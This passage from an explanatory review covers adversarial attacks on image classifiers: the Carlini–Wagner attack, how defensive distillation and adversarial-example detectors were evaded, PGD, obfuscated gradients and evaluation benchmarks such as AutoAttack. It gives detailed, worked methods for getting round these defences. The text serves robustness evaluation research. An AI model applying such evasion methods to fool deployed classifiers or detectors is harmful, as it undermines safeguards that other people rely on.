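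They also studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to describe a layer's activations with a small number of features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 dictionary features on average and a PGD example activated 351. The fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128, so not every gradient attack activates many more features in that stage.

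The toy experiments show that superposition affects vulnerability and that robustness affects superposition. In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could change only robustness. They had no way to reduce superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether doing so makes adversarial examples rarer. They acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

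## How does the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation?

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong answer, while the fast gradient sign method and PGD search for a wrong answer within a fixed perturbation budget. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call the first kind minimum-norm attacks and the second fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm attack gives one distance for each image, and from those distances a researcher can estimate accuracy at every budget at once.

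### From a constraint to a penalty

Let x be an image with n coordinates, t the class the attacker wants, and C(x) the class the network predicts. The attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second condition keeps every pixel between zero and full intensity. The first condition is harder to handle because the predicted class changes in jumps. Almost every small change to the image leaves the class the same, so its gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow.

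Carlini and Wagner replace the first condition with a penalty f, a function that is zero or negative when the network predicts t and positive otherwise. They then add the penalty to the distance:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ) such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant c sets how much distance the attacker will accept in return for a lower penalty. Szegedy and colleagues had already used an objective of this form, with cross-entropy as the penalty and an optimiser called L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and chose one based on the logits:

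f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target, so the penalty is that logit minus the target's. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit before the penalty stops falling. In the main attacks κ is 0, so the penalty stops falling once the two logits are equal. If κ is 5, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher, at which point softmax gives the target about 148 times the probability of the next most likely class.

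### A worked example with three logits

Suppose a network gives an image the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and the attacker wants the third class. The penalty starts at 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. A real attack adjusts every pixel, but to keep the arithmetic short, let the attacker move only along one fixed direction. After an ℓ2 distance s, the logits are

Z = (2.0 − 2s, 1.0 + s, 0.1 + 3s)

The first class has the highest score among the non-target classes until s = 1/3, where the second class overtakes it. The penalty is 1.9 − 5s before that point and 0.9 − 2s after it, reaching zero at s = 0.45. An untargeted attacker could stop just past s = 1/3, where the network already misclassifies the input.

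The ℓ2 attack squares the distance, so for each c it minimises s² + c·f(s). A binary search over c between 0 and 1 goes as follows, after a first attempt at c = 1:

| c | Best s | Logits | Penalty | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.10, 1.45, 1.45 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.10, 1.45, 1.45 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.10 | 0.23 | No |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.25, 1.375, 1.225 | 0.15 | No |
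| 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 1.125, 1.4375, 1.4125 | 0.025 | No |

When c is too small, the distance term outweighs the penalty and the image does not reach the target class. The search converges on c = 0.45, the smallest value that works. Requiring more confidence increases the distance. With κ = 0.5, the attacker has to go to s = 0.7, where the logits are 0.6, 1.7 and 2.2.

Every c above 0.45 gives the same answer here, because the objective has only one minimum. In a real network, a large c can lead the search to a worse solution, because the penalty determines the first steps regardless of the distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best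 possible c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

The search takes a lot of computation. To compare penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. That makes 200,000 iterations for one image and one target. Much of this was a precaution, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 iterations.

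### Valid pixels, restarts and rounding

Adam has no built-in way to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner get round this by optimising a new variable w, which can take any value, and setting each pixel to

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and w = 2 gives 0.98. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner's code stretches the range very slightly.

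Carlini and Wagner also tried two simpler methods. One clips the pixels after each step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum between steps. The other clips them inside the objective, where a pixel that has gone well past 1 has a gradient of zero and can get stuck. The tanh substitution is convenient, but the attack's strength does not depend on it. With the logit penalty and random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

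Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point better than those close to it but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, the attack restarts from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

Finally, the attack rounds each pixel value to the nearest of 256 intensity levels, because image files store only whole levels. Earlier work mostly ignored this step, which did little harm when a perturbation moved each pixel by 25 levels. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance to the easiest wrong class was 0.17, or about 0.8 of a level per coordinate if spread evenly, so rounding could undo an attack. When it did, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, which always worked. Their success rates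 count only images that still fool the network after rounding.

### Why the choice of penalty matters

Carlini and Wagner report a factor of three in quality between the best and worst of the seven penalties. These are their MNIST results for random targets with the tanh substitution:

| Penalty | Success rate | Average distance when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
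| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between logits, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The low averages in the second and third rows are misleading because they leave out the harder images on which those penalties failed. The table's distances are about twice those in the paper's main results, where the finished attack averages 1.76 on MNIST. The table's distances may be squared, so they are best used only to compare the penalties.

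Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to how the gradient changes during the search. The image moves only if c times the gradient of the penalty exceeds the gradient of the distance term. For cross-entropy, they report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, roughly a millionth, at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. No single c works throughout, because a c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large by the end, when the penalty far outweighs the distance term.

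This explanation fits a penalty on the probability itself better than it fits cross-entropy. Let F be the target's probability. The slope of F with respect to the target's logit is F(1 − F), which is about a millionth when F is a millionth. The slope of −log F is −(1 − F), which is almost −1 at the same point. The results in the table are consistent with this. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but attacks using it always succeeded, at distances about a quarter larger than with the logit penalty. Attacks using the penalty on probabilities below 0.5 failed almost half the time and needed an average c of a million.

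The logit penalty avoids the problem because logits change more evenly. On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit rose almost linearly between the clean image and the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. Its slope is therefore similar at both ends, so a single value of c can work for the whole search.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack works by elimination. It runs the ℓ2 attack, estimates how much each pixel's change helped lower the penalty, and permanently restores the least useful pixel to its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails.

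The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is nonzero only for the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the norm penalises only the first, so the optimiser shrinks the first while the second grows, and then does the reverse. The ℓ∞ attack therefore replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. When all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and repeats the optimisation, stopping when it can no longer get every change below τ.

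Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest wrong class as the target, their ℓ2 attack had an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On MNIST, with random targets, their ℓ0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better version of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to choose influential pixels to add to the set it changes.

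The ℓ∞ attack improved less on earlier work. Its average distance to the easiest class on CIFAR-10 was 0.0092, which is worse than the 0.0078 reached by an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, although the paper claims that its attacks are never worse. It did better on hard targets. To make an ImageNet classifier choose the class it had rated least likely, it needed 0.01 on average, or two and a half levels per coordinate, compared with 0.03 for the iterated method. The paper also states that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired label on ImageNet. The averages support this only for untargeted attacks, which needed 0.004, or about one level.

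### Defensive distillation

The main test of these attacks was a defence that had looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. Their version, defensive distillation, uses two networks of the same size and divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At a temperature of 10, the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 instead of the usual 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The defence has four steps:

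1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would discourage overconfidence and help the network generalise better. They also showed that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the trained weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature was reset to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

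They tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images from each benchmark, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image and changing at most 112 input features. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients almost disappeared, with an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 before the defence. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, and wrote that it was not clear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

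The gradients had instead disappeared because the logits were so large. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to fit the same labels. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST, the logits' absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

In the three-class example, the logits would become 200, 100 and 10. At a temperature of 1, the third class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁹⁰, or 10⁻⁸³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero along with its gradient. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used all take gradients through the softmax, so they had no gradient to follow, which is an example of gradient masking.

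Another version of JSMA uses the logits directly, but it also fails, because it weights all logits equally, a flaw that larger logits make worse. For example, it will not change a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same change raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15.

The Carlini–Wagner penalty compares the target's logit only with the largest other logit and does not use the softmax. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which is largest, so in the worked example the two still tie at s = 0.45. Only the smallest successful c changes, from 0.45 to 0.0045, and the binary search finds the new value.

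All three attacks succeeded on every image tested against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Still, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the image changes each coordinate by less than three intensity levels. When they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, it had almost no correlation with the distance (−0.05), although JSMA's success rate fell sharply, as before.

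A smaller change to an existing attack, JSMA, had already broken defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified JSMA to divide the logits by the temperature before the softmax and to choose pixels by a slightly different score. On MNIST, the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against a network distilled at a temperature of 100, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

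Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a modified version.

### Attacking through another network

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, they could build examples against an undefended network and try them on the distilled one.

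The smallest successful perturbation is a poor choice for transferring to a second network, because it only just crosses the first network's boundary and the second's may lie slightly further away. Raising κ pushes the example deeper into the target class. Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred between them rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, where it levelled off near 100%.

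They then replaced the second network with one distilled at a temperature of 100. Transfer again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder without preventing it. Carlini and Wagner recommend this transfer test for any new defence because it can work even when the defence blocks the gradients completely. It does not measure the smallest perturbation, because a high κ makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

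### How close the result is to the true minimum

If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.33, the smallest perturbation for that image is at most 0.33. It could be much smaller, because the search may stop in a local minimum or use a poorly chosen value of c.

On a very small network, researchers can compute the true minimum perturbation and compare it with the one the attack finds. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units. They attacked ten images, each towards all nine wrong classes, using versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ∞ and ℓ1. They then used Reluplex, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, which either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. They located the minimum to within 0.001 by binary search over the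 distance.

Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average improvement over the attack was 11.6%, the same as for an adversarially trained version of the network, where 81 cases finished. The unfinished cases may have had larger gaps, and the network was tiny, so these figures are weak evidence about the gap on a large classifier.

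In many cases, the attack did much worse than its average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation it found. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target class. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction. When they first moved the image slightly towards the true closest adversarial example, gradient descent found it. Random first steps did not help much, which suggests that random restarts offer only limited protection against such misses.

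Later attacks search more efficiently. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) called the Carlini–Wagner attack the most effective white-box ℓ2 attack then available and introduced DDN, which found perturbations of comparable size in as few as 100 iterations. The fast minimum-norm attack, introduced by Pintor (2021) in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adjusts its limit on perturbation size as it runs. It performed about as well as the best ℓ2 attacks and found smaller perturbations than existing attacks in the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

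Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any attack. DDN came first in ℓ2, and the Carlini–Wagner attack was not among the top five. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, it was among the five worst. The limit put it at a disadvantage, since the original penalty comparison used 200,000 iterations, which need about 400,000 passes. The benchmark therefore shows that the attack is inefficient, but it doesn't show how small a perturbation the attack would find in a full run.

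No attack in the benchmark found the smallest known perturbation for every image, so Scionis and colleagues run several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. This tightens the upper bound on the minimum distance, but the attacks all follow gradients, so they can all miss the same adversarial example.

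## When can a robustness figure obtained by attack be trusted?

Accuracy under a weak attack is little evidence of robustness. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly built attacks suited to defences that had done well in their designers' own tests, and these attacks cut the defences' accuracy sharply, often to nearly zero. A figure deserves more trust if people who understand the defence have tried hard to break it, and if attacks that work in different ways give similar results. Even then, the figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

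### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most of these figures come from PGD or a variant of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that became standard. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every coordinate by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
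3. Return any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection in step 3,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Suppose a pixel's original value is 120 out of 255, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2, so the value must stay between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive twice, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value falls to 126. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

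Because the loss has many local maxima, an attacker usually runs PGD from several starting points and keeps the most harmful result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The maxima they found were far apart but had similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

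They also used PGD for training. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

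The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at a large budget, the networks learned to handle the perturbations it produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, since small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training at 8/255, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. The paper describes a small adversarial loss as a guarantee that no permitted attack will fool the network. This would hold if the inner maximum were computed exactly, but PGD finds only a lower bound on it, so a low loss after training does not rule out successful attacks that PGD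 missed.

### Detectors that did not detect

Other defences tried to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew the detector and its parameters, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

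One of the detectors was a second network trained to separate clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of adversarial examples made without taking the detector into account. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the input. They then ran their usual ℓ2 attack on this function with an ordinary digit as the target, so any successful attack fooled both networks. The attack always succeeded, and the average ℓ2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

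This was an adaptive attack. The detector had learned to recognise the output of one attack algorithm, which is much easier than recognising every input that fools the classifier.

### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation had already shown that a defence can stop an attack by spoiling the gradients it relies on. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this was common. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using the threat model from each defence's own paper.

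*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that cannot be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A pixel value of 0.69 gives the same code, so the derivative is zero.

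The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, each jump from 0 to 1 becomes a ramp. For JPEG compression, whose output looks much like its input, the attacker computes the gradient as if the step did nothing. The resulting gradient usually points in a useful direction, but it is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Using the smooth function for the output as well works much less well or not at all, because the attack is then aimed at a different classifier.

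Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices each time it runs. One of the nine defences resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to attack the average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker computes the gradient for many random choices and takes the mean:

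∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Suppose one entry of the gradient has a true average of 0.1 and the defence's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single sample has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the mean has the right sign 84% of the time. Since the attack adds up thousands of coordinates, it can often succeed with fewer samples. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off units inside the network.

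Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop before classifying, for instance to "purify" an image by moving it towards images that a generative model considers likely. Differentiating through hundreds of repeated operations gives gradients too small or too large to use. The attacker can avoid this by reparameterising the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, then searching over z and ignoring the loop. In practice, BPDA was often simpler, and it broke PixelDefend, a defence of this kind.

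The table gives one defence for each kind of obfuscated gradient (shattered, stochastic and vanishing, in that order), all at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Defence | Benchmark | Remedy | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
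| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model, was only partly broken. Reparameterising found adversarial examples among the model's own images that would have defeated a perfect version of the defence. The real version altered these images slightly, so they no longer fooled the classifier. An attack with BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time.

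Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose gradients were sound, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was higher alone, at about 50%, than when combined with thermometer encoding. The combined network was trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

### Signs of gradient masking

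Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking, each of which would be impossible or very unlikely if the attack were working properly.

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could have taken the same step and then improved on it, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Examples built on another network cut the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, when the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
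- An attack with no limit on its budget sometimes fails. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label that correctly for every class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none. In thousands of dimensions, blind guesses should do far worse than a directed search.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed, along with many new ones.

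Mądry and colleagues had already used the reasoning about grey images against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs do not cover every case of obfuscation, particularly in defences that inject noise into the network, so passing the test does not rule obfuscation out. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete. Evaluators need a better attack if a defence shows any of the signs, and may need one even if it shows none.

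A smooth-looking attack is also little reason to trust the robustness figure it produces. In a single small study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the label first changed distinguished these networks better.

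### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested in this way. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. In many cases the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

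One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was meant to spoil gradients. It replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient describes the loss only up to the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. As with thermometer encoding, the network would have been more robust with adversarial training alone.

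Another defence shows why averaging is not always enough. It adds noise to an image and measures how the gaps between the logits change. Adversarial examples found by a minimum-norm attack are so close to the boundary that noise often changes their label. Those found by PGD tend to have abnormally high confidence, which noise reduces. The detector looks for both effects, and its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had tried averaging PGD over the noise, but PGD still raised the confidence too high to avoid detection.

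Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective. They picked a clean image of another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits, so that its confidence would look normal. The detector then caught 17% of the examples. When they averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some clean images.

Randomised defences have a further problem that has little to do with gradients. A defence built on generative models resisted the usual attacks, but its accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand random perturbations of each image. This happened because its answers varied so much between runs that it misclassified even a clean image 5% to 10% of the time. If the runs are independent, an attacker who submits a clean image twenty times has a 64% to 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. To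 avoid counting such chance errors when attacking a defence based on random resizing, Athalye and colleagues considered an attack successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They still reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Their cases support only the weaker claim that a fixed attack isn't enough. People designed all thirteen attacks, so the cases don't show whether a program could choose and adapt a strategy in the same way.

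### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed attack can still catch many mistakes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because many evaluations failed for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen step size. It has four components, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
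- APGD with a targeted loss runs the same search towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, using a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The ratio loss avoids the vanishing gradients that defeated earlier attacks on distilled networks. In its untargeted form, it is minus the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, where the first belongs to the correct class, this gives −1.0/1.9, or −0.53. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish but leaves the ratio at −0.53. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48%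 under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the targeted ratio loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. They also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and found a lower accuracy than the published figure for all nine.

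Adversarial training held up well. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 89.62% to 88.50% for their MNIST network. Several newer defences that had been reported as better than the CIFAR-10 network turned out to be worse. On the MNIST network, Square Attack did better than any of the three gradient attacks, though only by about two points. This is one of the warning signs above, and it counts against the conjecture that PGD is close to the strongest attack available.

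Even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness. It cut the accuracy of a network from the k-winners paper from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, almost entirely through Square Attack, but the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to nearly zero. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

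RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare models on the same benchmarks and budgets. It restricts entry to keep out defences that only disable gradients, and it invites adaptive attacks from outsiders. It lists AutoAttack's result alongside the lowest accuracy found by any evaluation, so a stronger attack can correct an entry.

Accuracy under attack has risen a good deal since 2020. The best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 scored 59.53%, and it later ranked 36th on RobustBench. On ImageNet at 4/255, the one model they tested scored 27.6%, while the adversarially trained Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 62.3%. Differences between the two ImageNet evaluations are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

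These gains still come mostly from adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this method scales poorly to large models and lowers clean accuracy, and that robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others. A high rank on an ℓ∞ leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of robustness to ℓ2 attacks, and even weaker evidence of robustness to changes that no norm describes well.

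### An estimate that is neither an attack nor a proof

Because any attack can miss adversarial examples, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score to measure robustness without an attack. It starts from a theorem. Let g be the margin between the predicted class and a rival, and let L be the steepest slope of g, measured in the dual norm, within a distance R of the image x. Then no perturbation smaller than both g(x)/L and R can make the rival win. For example, if the margin is 2, the steepest slope is 4 and R is at least 0.5, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can make the rival win.

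Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. The method draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a curve to those slopes using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It takes the upper end of the fitted curve as its estimate of L.

This last step makes the score an estimate rather than a proven bound. If the true steepest slope is 4 but the estimate is 2.5, the score is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and an attack of size 0.6 may succeed. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, the ℓ2 score was larger than an adversarial perturbation the Carlini–Wagner attack had already found, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Weng and colleagues reply that the excess was usually small and that for two other ImageNet networks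 it happened on at most 4% of images.

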